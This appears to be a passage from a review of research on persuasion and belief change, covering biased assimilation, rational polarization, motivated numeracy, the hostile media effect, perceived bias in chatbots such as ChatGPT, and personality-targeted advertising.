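Other research seems to suggest the opposite. Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and others gave students messages in favour of unwelcome policies, such as higher tuition fees. Students who expected the policy to affect them were less persuaded by weak arguments than other students, but more persuaded by strong ones. If having something at stake simply made people defensive, strong arguments should have persuaded them less. Kunda replies that people can read carefully and still be biased. The students may have recognised a strong argument as strong while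 still rating it lower than an equally strong argument for lower fees. Most of these experiments didn't include a message for the other side, so they can't show whether this happened.

The wish to be accurate also matters. Gerber and Green mention a death penalty experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which people's attitudes were closely related to their ratings of research, except among those told that their answers would be judged against a standard set by a panel of experts. This group presumably had the same prior beliefs as everyone else, so belief alone doesn't easily explain why the relationship disappeared. They may have read more carefully, but they may also have guessed what the experts would say instead of giving their own judgement.

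### Whether partisans learn in different directions

Ratings are a poor test of bias, so Gerber and Green look at how beliefs change. They describe a voter's belief about how corrupt a politician is with two numbers: a best guess, and a variance that measures how unsure the voter is. A news report also has a variance, which is large for a rumour and small for a thorough investigation. The voter's new guess is:

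new guess = old guess + (report − old guess) × old variance ÷ (old variance + report's variance)

If one voter rates the politician's corruption at 2 out of 10 and another at 6, and both trust a report of 8 as much as their own guess, they move to 5 and 7. Both move towards the report, and the first voter moves further despite finding it more surprising. Only a voter who ignored the report or moved away from it would break the rule.

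Gerber and Green then compared this prediction with American presidential approval. Democrats usually approve of a Democratic president more than Republicans do, but that could be because they want different things from a president. If half the students in a dormitory dislike Mexican food, mixed reviews of the tacos don't show that anyone is biased. A more informative test is whether both halves give better reviews when a better cook makes the same dish.

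Gerber and Green used Gallup polls from 1953 to 1988, leaving out each president's first year because there was no earlier figure to compare it with. Yearly changes in approval among Democrats and Republicans correlated at .77. They also used voters with no party as a benchmark because these voters have less reason to slant the news. When approval changed among them, it changed by about the same amount among Democrats and Republicans, and bad news for a party did not have a clearly smaller effect on its own supporters.

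This counts against the strong claim that partisans shut out bad news. It is less informative about a weaker bias, because there were only 29 yearly changes and the estimates are also compatible with Democrats discounting bad news by about a third. The data also don't cover presidents after 1988. Gerber and Green accept that selective reasoning may be more visible in people's immediate reactions, or in conflicts where feelings run higher.

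### When polarization can be rational

Gerber and Green thought that reasonable people would polarize only in unusual cases. One is when the evidence bears on several concerns that people weigh differently. One study might show that the death penalty deters murder, and another that innocent people are sometimes executed. After reading both, someone who cares most about murder rates may become more supportive of the death penalty, while someone horrified by wrongful executions may become less supportive.

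Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that even people judging the same factual claim can diverge after seeing the same evidence. Two spectators look at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is. They reason equally well from the same board, but reach opposite conclusions because they hold different background beliefs about who is playing white.

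Two people who disagree only about the claim itself can't move in opposite directions on the same evidence. They must agree on the likelihood ratio, as Anna and Ben did, so they multiply their odds by the same number. Jern and colleagues proved which arrangements of beliefs allow opposite movement. All of them include a further factor that affects the evidence other than through the claim, as the colour of Smith's pieces does.

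Jern and colleagues offer two ways this could apply to the death penalty. In the first, Anna thinks that the death penalty probably deters murder but that most experts probably think it doesn't. Ben thinks that it probably doesn't deter murder but that most experts think it does. Both assume that when the experts are right, 90% of studies find the truth, and that when they are wrong, studies are as likely to find one result as the other. Two studies will then contradict each other 50% of the time if the experts are wrong, but only 18% of the time if they are right. So Anna and Ben both take a pair of conflicting studies as evidence that the experts are wrong. For Anna, this is evidence for deterrence. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose, her estimate of the probability that the death penalty deters murder rises from 0.80 to 0.88, while Ben's falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

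It seems unusual for both sides to think the experts are against them, and the second explanation doesn't require it. Here, people have beliefs about how strong the deterrent effect is, from very weak to very strong. One study reports a very strong effect and the other a very weak one, so they can't both be right. Anna thinks a very strong effect is likely and a very weak one unlikely, so she treats the second study as a fluke and becomes surer that the death penalty works. Ben does the opposite. When Jern and colleagues tried random sets of probabilities in models of these kinds, about 5% to 12% of the sets made two people's beliefs diverge, so divergence doesn't depend on one carefully chosen set of numbers.

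They tested the idea by giving 417 people a medical puzzle. A patient had one of four diseases, two in each of two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants said which class the patient's disease probably belonged to, then saw two contradictory test results. For some participants, one test pointed to the most common disease in the likelier class and the other to a rare disease in the other class. These participants should have dismissed the test for the rare disease and become more certain of their first answer. For others, the tests pointed to diseases that should have made them less certain. A control group saw tests that named only the class, which should not have changed their certainty.

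When a question reminded participants that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% of those who should have become more certain did so, compared with 22% of the control group. Without the reminder, they were still significantly more likely than the control group to become more certain, but their most common response was to become less certain. So background beliefs affected how people responded to the same kind of conflict, even in a puzzle where nobody cared about the answer, though many people still didn't reason as they should have according to the model. Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results can't rule out that the students held the beliefs described in the models.

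In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out a limit to explanations of this kind. The standard Bayesian assumptions require a person's current opinion to match their estimate of their own future rational opinion. Before Ben reads the first study, he gives it a 35% chance of finding deterrence, which would raise his belief to 0.43, and a 65% chance of finding the opposite, which would lower it to about 0.08. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.20, which is what he believes already, so he can't expect the study to push him one way. In real life, people often can predict which way their opinions will move. A student who moves to a very left-wing city, for example, may be able to predict becoming more left-wing. Different background beliefs don't explain this, so either such drift is irrational or, as Dorst argues, the standard assumptions are too strict.

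### Whether skill with numbers makes it worse

If bias came from poor reasoning, people who reason well should show less of it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this with a table of results that is easy to misread. Suppose crime fell in 225 cities that banned carrying concealed handguns and rose in 75, while among cities without a ban it fell in 105 and rose in 20. Crime fell in 84% of the cities without a ban and 75% of those with one, so the cities without a ban did better. A reader who compares only the 225 and the 105 could think the ban works.

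Some participants saw a table of this kind presented as a test of a skin cream, and others saw the same numbers presented as a study of a gun ban. People who were good with numbers read the skin cream table more accurately. With the gun ban, answers split along political lines and became less accurate, and the split was larger among people who were best with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that these people used their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suited their political group. They call this motivated numeracy.

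This is a stronger test than a rating of how convincing a study is, because participants only had to say what the table showed. Whether gun bans reduce crime shouldn't affect the answer. But prior beliefs could still affect how carefully people check. People who get a restaurant bill for twice what they expected will usually add it up again, and those who are good at arithmetic are more likely to find any mistake. Similarly, participants whose first impression of the table agreed with their beliefs had less reason to check it. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) reconstructed Kahan's proposed mechanism and found that it involves a lot of motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning.

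It is also doubtful that the larger split among numerate people is a general effect. Kahan and Peters later reported similar results from a large online sample. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, found no such effect in a large probability sample of Americans, which should represent the population better than volunteers do. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* found motivated reasoning but did not reproduce the extra effect of numeracy. Hutmacher et al. (2021), in *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*, asked 417 Americans to judge two invented studies of mask mandates in schools. People preferred the study that supported their views, but those better with numbers were less biased.

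The finding that people judge political data partly by whether the result suits their side has held up better than the claim that skill with numbers makes this worse. Such skill may still help people defend a belief in some settings, but it isn't safe to assume that the most capable readers are the most biased.

### Separating what people want from what they believe

It matters to a persuader which explanation is right. If Ben rates a study poorly because of what he already believes, more good studies should keep shifting his view. If he rates it poorly because of what he wants to believe, he may keep looking for objections until he can't find any more.

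Most political experiments can't separate bias from reasonable inference by people with different starting points. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual designs often undermine researchers' conclusions. In a typical experiment, the researcher randomly decides whether a study finds that a gun ban reduced or increased crime, then compares how Democrats and Republicans rate it. Participants' party isn't randomly assigned, and Democrats and Republicans differ in which result they want, which result they expect, what they have read and whom they trust. Changing the result therefore makes the study both less welcome and more surprising to one side.

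Druckman and McGrath (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. They argue that the evidence used to argue that conservatives reject climate science because they dislike its conclusions fits equally well with everyone trying to be accurate but disagreeing about which evidence is credible.

Researchers can measure prior beliefs and adjust for them, but this only partly solves the problem. They would also need to know how firmly each person holds the belief, which few studies measure. And if people formed the belief partly because they wanted it to be true, adjusting for it removes part of the effect researchers are looking for.

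A better test for bias varies what people want to be true and keeps everything else the same. Kunda describes a 1951 experiment in which children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a pack, knowing what proportion of the cards had pictures. More of them guessed that they would draw a picture when it would win them a point than when it would lose them one. They had the same information in both cases, so prior belief can't explain the difference. But the children may have guessed hopefully without thinking that a picture was more likely.

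Another experiment used a puzzle about a hit-and-run accident in which a witness says the car was green. People usually rely on the witness and ignore how common green cars are. Participants told to answer as a lawyer for the green car company did use that information, and gave lower estimates of the probability that the car was green when green cars were rare. The role gave them a reason to want a particular answer without telling them anything about the accident. But Kunda notes that the role may have just made them think harder, since nobody checked whether they would also have used the information when it hurt their client.

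A good political version would take a question on which people have no prior beliefs, randomly give some a reason to prefer one answer and others a reason to prefer the opposite, and then show everyone the same evidence. Harder thinking alone couldn't explain a gap between groups who wanted opposite answers. But if the reason is a small payment, it may not have much in common with loyalty to a party that someone has supported for thirty years.

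Researchers also have to allow for people who don't mean what they say. In 1980, under a Democratic president, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that the US economy had improved over the past year. In 1992, under a Republican, Republicans were more likely to say so. Gerber and Green ask whether people really believed this, and suggest checking whether they spent and invested accordingly. Paying people for correct answers could discourage them from answering just to support their party. But if payment narrows the gap between the parties, researchers still have to work out whether it changed how people reasoned or only what they were willing to say.

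## The hostile media effect and judgements of the source

People who read an argument also form an opinion of whoever presents it. In the hostile media effect, opposed partisans each see the same coverage as biased against their own side. Journalists who cover a dispute evenly, for example, often hear from both sides that the report was slanted against them. Biased assimilation suggests instead that partisans should be happy with balanced news, since they accept the half that agrees with them and find fault with the rest.

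The classic experiment is in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985). Ross and Lepper had also worked on the 1979 death penalty experiment, and the new research began with an apparent exception to its findings. Three days before the 1980 US presidential election, the researchers telephoned 160 registered voters. About two thirds thought the media had been fair. Among those who saw a bias, 89% said it went against their own candidate. But supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan may have followed different news, so both groups could have been right. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of each candidate to rate the same articles, and these raters did not generally see the articles as hostile. Few of them felt strongly about either candidate, and the election was over, so the researchers looked for an issue that people still cared about.

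### One set of broadcasts, two complaints

In September 1982, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Beirut, soon after Israeli forces had moved into the west of the city. People disagreed strongly about how responsible Israel was. Vallone and colleagues showed 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre to 144 Stanford students, of whom 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 generally pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. Before watching, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility on average, and the pro-Arab students 57%. Most students watched in small groups with students from more than one side.

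| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

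Each side thought that the broadcasts and their editors favoured the other. The two sides even disagreed about how many of the references to Israel were favourable. Their estimates could be checked against a transcript, but Vallone and colleagues didn't do this, so they couldn't say which side was closer to the truth.

The neutral students agreed more with the pro-Israeli students on every question, but Vallone and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the coverage was critical of Israel. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it. And the neutral students who knew as much about the conflict as a typical partisan gave ratings about midway between the two sides.

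Among both pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students, those who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side (the correlations were .31 and .41, respectively). An informed viewer can think of more facts that a programme left out. But the students who felt they knew most also tended to be the most emotionally involved, so it is hard to tell whether knowledge or involvement mattered.

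All these answers are judgements of the coverage, so they don't show whether it changed anybody's view of Israel.

### Why balanced coverage can look hostile

Partisans may agree about what a programme contained but apply different standards of fairness. Suppose Maria thinks 80% of the good evidence supports higher taxes, while Tom thinks only 20% does. A programme that divides its time equally gives each side 30 percentage points less than its supporter thinks it deserves. Both will call it biased, even though both heard it correctly.

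This would largely solve the puzzle, because the students in 1979 judged two studies one at a time, while the students in 1985 judged somebody else's selection of material. Maria can find the evidence for higher taxes convincing, find the evidence against them weak, and complain that the programme gave the weak evidence half an hour. Vallone and colleagues argue that biased assimilation helps produce the hostile media effect, because people who have judged evidence this way for years will believe that the truth is heavily on their side. Maria's complaint can also be reasonable, because equal time misleads viewers if she is right about the 80%.

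The two sides reported different content, which different standards don't explain. One possible reason is selective recall, in which people remember attacks on their side better than praise for it. Another is selective categorization, in which both sides remember the same passage but disagree about whom it favours. If an economist on the programme says a tax rise would bring in "some" revenue, Maria may hear a criticism while Tom hears an endorsement.

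Vallone and colleagues tested whether differences in perceived content explained the whole effect. When they adjusted statistically for the content that students reported, the two sides still disagreed strongly about how fair the coverage was, so different standards seemed to matter too. In *The Causes of Hostile Media Judgments*, Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1994) showed television coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and the abortion debate to people on both sides of each issue, then tested what they remembered and how biased they thought the coverage was. The results also gave some support to the different-standards explanation, and suggested that people who already think the media are biased carry this belief over to particular programmes.

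Later work gives more support to categorization. Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004) compared all three explanations among 87 supporters and 63 opponents of genetically modified food. The two sides applied different standards and categorized the same content differently, but only the difference in categorization appeared to explain the hostile media effect. The study covered one topic and 150 people, so different standards may still matter elsewhere.

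None of this explains why people would see a news report as hostile but a mixed set of research findings as friendly. Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, suspected that the size of the audience matters. They gave supporters and opponents of genetically modified food the same text, presented as a news story or as a student's essay. The supporters included biotechnology researchers and the opponents included members of a food cooperative, according to the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences' *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*. Both sides saw the news story as biased against them. When they thought a student had written it, the effect disappeared, and on some measures each side saw the text as favouring its own view.

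Gunther and Schmitt's explanation is that people who read a newspaper story think about its effect on everyone else who will read it. Maria may be confident that a weak argument against higher taxes won't persuade her, but worry that it will persuade thousands of others. Few people will see a student's essay, so Maria can judge it by its effect on her own opinion.

The experiment shows that the label on a text can reverse how partisans judge it. It is weaker evidence about audience size, because newspapers and students differ in other ways too. For example, readers expect a newspaper to be impartial and may suspect its owners of having an agenda. *In the Eye of the Beholder* describes two experiments in which supporters of Israel and of Palestine each saw a balanced set of photographs as biased towards the other side. The first experiment also varied the apparent reach of the photographs,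 but this made no difference.

### How large the effect is

Hansen and Kim's 2011 meta-analysis of 34 studies found an average correlation of .296 for the hostile media effect (95% confidence interval .223 to .367), which is usually considered moderate. The effect was larger among people who were more involved in the issue, but it also appeared among those who were not very involved.

Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, criticises Hansen and Kim's statistical methods and choice of studies. Some of their 34 studies were surveys about news in general, where the two sides may have had different reports in mind. Others measured how much bias people saw but not which side they thought it favoured. Krismer kept only studies in which both sides judged the same material on a scale running from bias against one side to bias against the other. This left 23 studies with 46 results, in which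 the two sides' ratings were 0.67 standard deviations apart on average (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). Hansen and Kim's correlation is equivalent to a gap of about 0.62 if the two sides are equal in number, so the stricter selection made little difference.

The 1985 experiment's gap of 2.24 standard deviations was the largest of the 46, more than three times the average of 0.67, and later studies have tended to find smaller effects. The average also includes cases in which both sides agreed about the direction of the bias. If conservatives and liberals both think a programme leans left, but conservatives think it leans further, the gap counts towards the average even though the liberals don't see the programme as hostile. So the meta-analysis shows that people's politics affect how they see coverage, but it doesn't show that both sides usually see it as biased against them.

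Krismer also checked the audience explanation. The average gap was 0.71 for material presented as reaching a wide audience and about 0.30 for material presented as reaching few people. The difference was in the direction Gunther and Schmitt predicted, but was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = .07).

### A speaker with an unwelcome opinion

A persuader should care which source the audience thinks a text comes from if that label can change how biased the text seems. Arpan and Raney (2003), in *An experimental investigation of news source and the hostile media effect*, gave 203 people a balanced story about their home-town college football team. Participants saw the story as less hostile when it seemed to come from their own town's newspaper than when it seemed to come from a rival town's or a neutral town's. These are judgements of the source, though,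 and a persuader also needs to know whether they change how much the message persuades people.

Bonomi (2026), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, tested this by giving the speaker an opinion on an unrelated subject. In the main experiment, Americans first stated their views on abortion. Some then read a message for or against US membership of the CPTPP, a trade agreement mostly among Pacific countries. Others read the same trade message from a speaker who also took a position on abortion, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether they supported joining the agreement. The table shows how each message changed the percentage of people in favour, compared with the control group:

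| Trade message | Alone | With an abortion stance the reader shared | With an abortion stance the reader opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For joining | +2 | +4 | −11 |
| Against joining | −48 | −48 | −28 |

The trade messages' effects were 13 and 20 percentage points smaller among people who had heard the speaker give an opinion on abortion that they disagreed with. The message against joining was effective enough to still work on these people. The message for joining had a small effect to begin with, and it left them less supportive than people who had read nothing. Guess and Coppock rarely found such backlash when they presented evidence by itself, so a disliked speaker may be more likely to cause it than unwelcome evidence.

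Inferring the speaker's party from the abortion stance probably doesn't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared among independents and in a follow-up where Bonomi described the speaker as non-partisan. In that follow-up, the message for joining did 11 points worse among pro-choice readers when it included an anti-abortion stance. The drop disappeared when Bonomi attributed the two passages to different speakers. This is strong evidence that readers were reacting to the speaker, since merely thinking about abortion would have affected them in both cases.

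In a second experiment, when the speaker supported a ban on adoption by transgender people, support for a proposal to cut income taxes and raise sales taxes was about 8 points lower among opponents of the ban. Supporters of the ban were no more persuaded than usual. Bonomi found little sign that a speaker's views on trade or tax changed how people responded to messages about abortion or adoption.

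Bonomi favours an explanation based on identity, in which moral disagreement makes people see the speaker as belonging to an opposing group and pull away from whatever that group seems to believe. People could also reasonably trust a speaker less after learning that they have different values, but Bonomi objects that agreement should then raise trust. Suppose a reader assumes that half of all speakers share her view on abortion. Her trust in an unknown speaker is then the average of her trust in speakers who agree with her and speakers who don't, so learning that a speaker agrees should raise her trust as much as learning that a speaker disagrees lowers it. Yet agreement added almost nothing to the effect of the trade messages.

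The objection depends on what readers assume about a speaker who hasn't mentioned abortion. If they assume that 80% of such speakers agree with them, then:

expected gain from agreement = loss from disagreement × (20 ÷ 80)

A loss of 20 points would then correspond to a gain of only 5. Bonomi estimated a gain of 0.6 points for the message against joining, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so a gain of 5 is compatible with the data. People often assume that others share their views, and pro-choice readers were a clear majority in these experiments. So the results count against the simplest version of the trust explanation, but they don't rule out that readers were making a sensible inference about whom to believe.

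### Whether people think chatbots take sides

An AI system has no party membership or home town, which might make it seem more impartial than a person. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) reports an experiment on news stories attributed to human or AI journalists. People trusted the human journalists more but thought the AI journalists were less biased. Labelling a message as AI-written could therefore make it less persuasive by lowering trust or more persuasive by lowering suspicion of bias, and we can't tell from these ratings which effect is larger. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking to a human, so AI persuasion doesn't seem to depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine.

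People may not continue to see AI as impartial. President Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke", and activists on the left have urged people to give up ChatGPT, partly because of political donations by AI companies and their executives. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, asked Americans about ChatGPT's politics in December 2025 and January 2026. Most people who had received no warning about bias did not have strong opinions, but Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. This is more lopsided than the classic hostile media effect, in which both sides see bias against themselves. Participants answered just after ChatGPT had tried to change their minds about economics, which may have affected their answers. Their perceptions also don't show whether a chatbot actually slants its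 answers to suit the user.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's main aim was to find out whether suspicion of bias makes a chatbot less persuasive. Their 2,144 participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-4.1, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view over three rounds of messages. Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four groups:

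- The control group saw a blank waiting screen.
- A second group read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, without any mention of which way.
- A third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Republicans read that it leaned left, and Democrats that it leaned right.
- A fourth group read the same warning, plus details linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the opposing party, with a photograph of Altman beside one of its leaders.

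Both versions gave true details about Altman. Republicans learned about his donations to Democrats and his comparison of Trump to Hitler, while Democrats learned about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund.

Agreement with the mistaken belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 in the group with the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 in the group with the longer one. The longer warning reduced the change by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning about bias, which also advised caution, made no detectable difference. This makes it less likely that people resisted only because the researchers had told them to be careful.

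The 28% may be an underestimate. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people because they agreed with a mistaken belief, and some of them would probably have given a lower answer the second time even without a conversation. The study had no control group without a conversation, so we can't tell how many. If 0.3 of the 1.20 points had nothing to do with ChatGPT, the longer warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 0.90, or 38%.

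Participants who had read either partisan warning also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive, so in this case perceived persuasiveness and attitude change both fell. The effect did not clearly differ between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans.

People who had read the longer warning wrote more than the control group and argued back more, according to a language model that compared the transcripts in pairs. They did not become clearly more dismissive, which suggests that they engaged with ChatGPT rather than ignoring it. Edwards and Smith found a similar response when students read arguments they disagreed with, but here a few sentences about the source were enough to prompt it. ChatGPT was being used to correct misconceptions, and the researchers had told it not to make up evidence, so the warnings mostly protected those misconceptions.

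## Personality, demographics and experience

People's prior beliefs and opinions of a source vary by topic, but their age, education and personality stay much the same. A persuader who learned these characteristics once could use them for every message. They might help the persuader choose whom to write to, if some people are easier to persuade in general, or which arguments to use, if different arguments suit different people.

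Suppose an article full of statistics moves younger readers by 8 percentage points and older readers by 4, while a personal story moves them by 6 and 3. Younger readers are easier to persuade, so a campaign with a small budget should probably write to them first. But the statistics work best for both groups, so knowing a reader's age doesn't help the campaign choose a message. If the story moved older readers by 6 points instead of 3, the best message would differ by age, which is called a crossover interaction, and the campaign should send older readers the story.

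### Who is easier to persuade

The psychologist William McGuire argued that a message has to pass two hurdles, because a reader must first take it in and then accept it:

chance of persuasion = chance of taking the message in × chance of accepting it once taken in

More intelligent readers should be more likely to understand a message but less likely to accept it once they do, because they think of more objections. For example, a less intelligent reader might have a 90% chance of understanding a simple message and a 40% chance of then accepting it, while a more intelligent reader has chances of 100% and 20%. The message then has a 36% chance of persuading the first reader and a 20% chance of persuading the second. If a more complicated message lowers their chances of understanding to 30% and 90%, and their chances of acceptance stay the same, the chances of persuasion become 12% and 18%,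 so the more intelligent reader is now easier to persuade.

Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood pooled the experiments on this question in 1992 and found that more intelligent people changed their views less on average. This suggests that acceptance mattered more than understanding in most of those experiments. Rhodes and Wood also found that people with moderate self-esteem changed their views the most. This fits McGuire's theory if people with low self-esteem take in less of a message and people with high self-esteem accept less of it.

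Men and women differ only slightly in how easily they are persuaded. Alice Eagly and Linda Carli reviewed 148 studies of social influence in 1981 and found that persuasive messages moved women more than men by 0.16 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen woman would be more persuadable than a randomly chosen man about 55% of the time. The difference was larger in studies by male researchers, so it may partly reflect the topics those researchers chose or which results they reported.

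Lumen Learning's textbook page describes adults aged 18 to 25 as more persuadable than older ones. It relies on 1989 research by Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin, which used surveys that interviewed the same American voters more than once. Young adults' opinions were less stable, but those opinions could have changed for many reasons besides persuasive messages. Later work by Penny Visser and Krosnick suggests that openness to change rises again in old age.

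An early example of a crossover interaction involved education. During the Second World War, Hovland's group played American soldiers radio talks arguing that the war with Japan would be long. One version gave only the arguments for this view, and another also mentioned the arguments against it. The one-sided talk worked better on soldiers who had not finished high school, and the two-sided talk worked better on those who had.

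Knowledge of a topic seems to make people harder to persuade, but also more sensitive to the quality of an argument. In 1985, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave students messages about protecting the environment. Students who could recall more about the subject changed their views less and paid more attention to how good the arguments were, while those who could recall little were more easily swayed by the length of a message. So experts may be reasonably open to a strong argument even if a weak one is unlikely to persuade them.

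### Summaries and forum arguments

*Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* tested whether personality and prior belief affect which kind of argument persuades people. Lukin and colleagues recruited 637 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and used a ten-item questionnaire to score each of their Big Five traits from 1 to 7. The average scores were close to published norms. Participants had to pass a reading test, so they probably read the arguments more carefully than most people browsing a forum.

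Participants answered a question such as whether the death penalty should be allowed, read a text about it, and then answered the question again. The other topics were abortion, gun control, gay marriage, evolution and climate change. Some texts were balanced summaries from ProCon.org. For the rest, Lukin and colleagues chose short online forum exchanges that annotators had rated as either very factual or very emotional. In one factual exchange, a user listed the costs of an execution, and another replied that the room and table were reusable and that the drugs cost Texas only $86.08. In an emotional one, a user wrote that anybody who breaks into a home and threatens a family deserves at least serious injury.

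The experiment produced 5,185 responses, of which 3,185 were to summaries, 1,020 to factual exchanges and 980 to emotional ones. The table shows how far people's answers moved on average. "Neutral" covers everyone who did not start close to either end of the scale.

| | Entrenched | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Factual exchange | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Emotional exchange | 0.35 | 0.37 |
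| All texts | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The summaries moved people significantly more than the forum exchanges did, and the factual and emotional exchanges did not differ clearly from each other. The balanced summary worked best for both neutral and entrenched people, and there was no significant interaction between prior belief and type of argument, so there is no sign that the two groups needed different kinds of argument.

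Without a control group, it is hard to tell how much of this movement was persuasion. A balanced summary doesn't argue for either side, so the figures probably count movement in both directions. If so, anyone who placed the slider slightly differently the second time would count as having changed their mind. People at the very end of the scale can move by accident in only one direction, which could explain part of the gap between entrenched and neutral people.

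Participants also gave their second answer with the argument still on screen, so the experiment can't show whether any change lasted, even briefly, after they stopped reading. The gap between entrenched and neutral people would be 2 percentage points if the slider ran from 1 to 5, but Lukin and colleagues also describe it as running from −5 to 5, which would make the gap less than 1 percentage point.

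### What personality added

Lukin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict whether each person's response would be a large move towards "no", a large move towards "yes", or neither. They used equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right a third of the time. One version used the person's prior belief and, for the forum exchanges, how factual or emotional the text was. Another also used the person's personality scores.

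They judged the predictions mainly by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of responses put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of responses belonging in a category that the classifier puts there).

| | F1 without personality | F1 with all five traits | Correct without personality | Correct with all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced summary | 0.51 | 0.52 | 57% | 58% |
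| Factual exchange | 0.46 | 0.49 | 49% | 50% |
| Emotional exchange | 0.44 | 0.56 | 53% | 56% |

Lukin and colleagues found that personality clearly improved F1 only for emotional exchanges, and even there accuracy rose by just 3 percentage points. When they added one trait at a time, openness helped most, raising F1 from 0.44 to 0.51. Conscientiousness and agreeableness each raised it to 0.48. For factual exchanges, only agreeableness helped.

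From this, they concluded that emotional arguments are more convincing to people who are open, conscientious or agreeable. But the fact that a trait improves a classifier's predictions doesn't show the direction of its effect. If disagreeable people changed their views a lot after reading an emotional exchange and agreeable people hardly changed theirs, knowing how agreeable someone was would improve the predictions just as much. The trait might also predict which way people move instead of how far. Open people tend to be more liberal, for example, so they may be more likely to move towards "yes" on gay marriage whatever they read. The classifier had no information about political ideology, so it couldn't separate the effect of openness from that of ideology.

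A direct test would compare the average change in belief among people with high and low scores on a trait after each kind of argument, but Lukin and colleagues don't report these averages. They also draw strong conclusions from small differences. They treat a rise in F1 from 0.51 to 0.52 as evidence that balanced summaries are more persuasive to open people, but adding neuroticism lowered the same score to 0.47. Their results are some evidence that personality is related to how people respond to emotional arguments, but a persuader couldn't use them to decide who should receive one.

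### Advertisements for introverts and extraverts

Other researchers have tested whether messages written for a particular personality work best on people who have it. Advertisers had long tailored messages to demographic groups such as single women or college students, according to Hirsh's *Personality-Targeted Advertisements*. In *Personalized Persuasion*, Hirsh, Kang and Bodenhausen (2012) tailored them to personality instead. They wrote five advertisements for one product, each aimed at one of the Big Five traits, and showed them to 324 people. The product was a mobile phone, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*.

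People rated a phone advertisement more highly the more it suited their personality. These ratings don't show whether the matched advertisement would sell more phones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), the work on political ads that O'Keefe criticised, also used ratings.

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three Facebook campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people, and measured what those people did. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, but it did let them target people who had liked a certain page. From a database of millions of users' likes and personality scores, the researchers knew that people who liked the science fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. They used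 one like per person as a rough guide to personality.

The largest campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. It reached 3,129,993 people and led to 390 purchases. The table shows the number of purchases per 100,000 people reached:

| Audience | Ads for introverts | Ads for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverted | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverted | 11.4 | 14.4 |

Each audience bought more after seeing the ads written for it, which is a crossover interaction. Matched ads led to 1.54 times as many purchases overall, or about one extra purchase for every 19,000 people reached. Most of the evidence comes from the introverts. The difference among extraverts, 117 purchases against 90 from audiences of similar size, could plausibly be due to chance. Matching made no difference to how many people clicked on the ads, so if it increased sales, it must have done so after the click.

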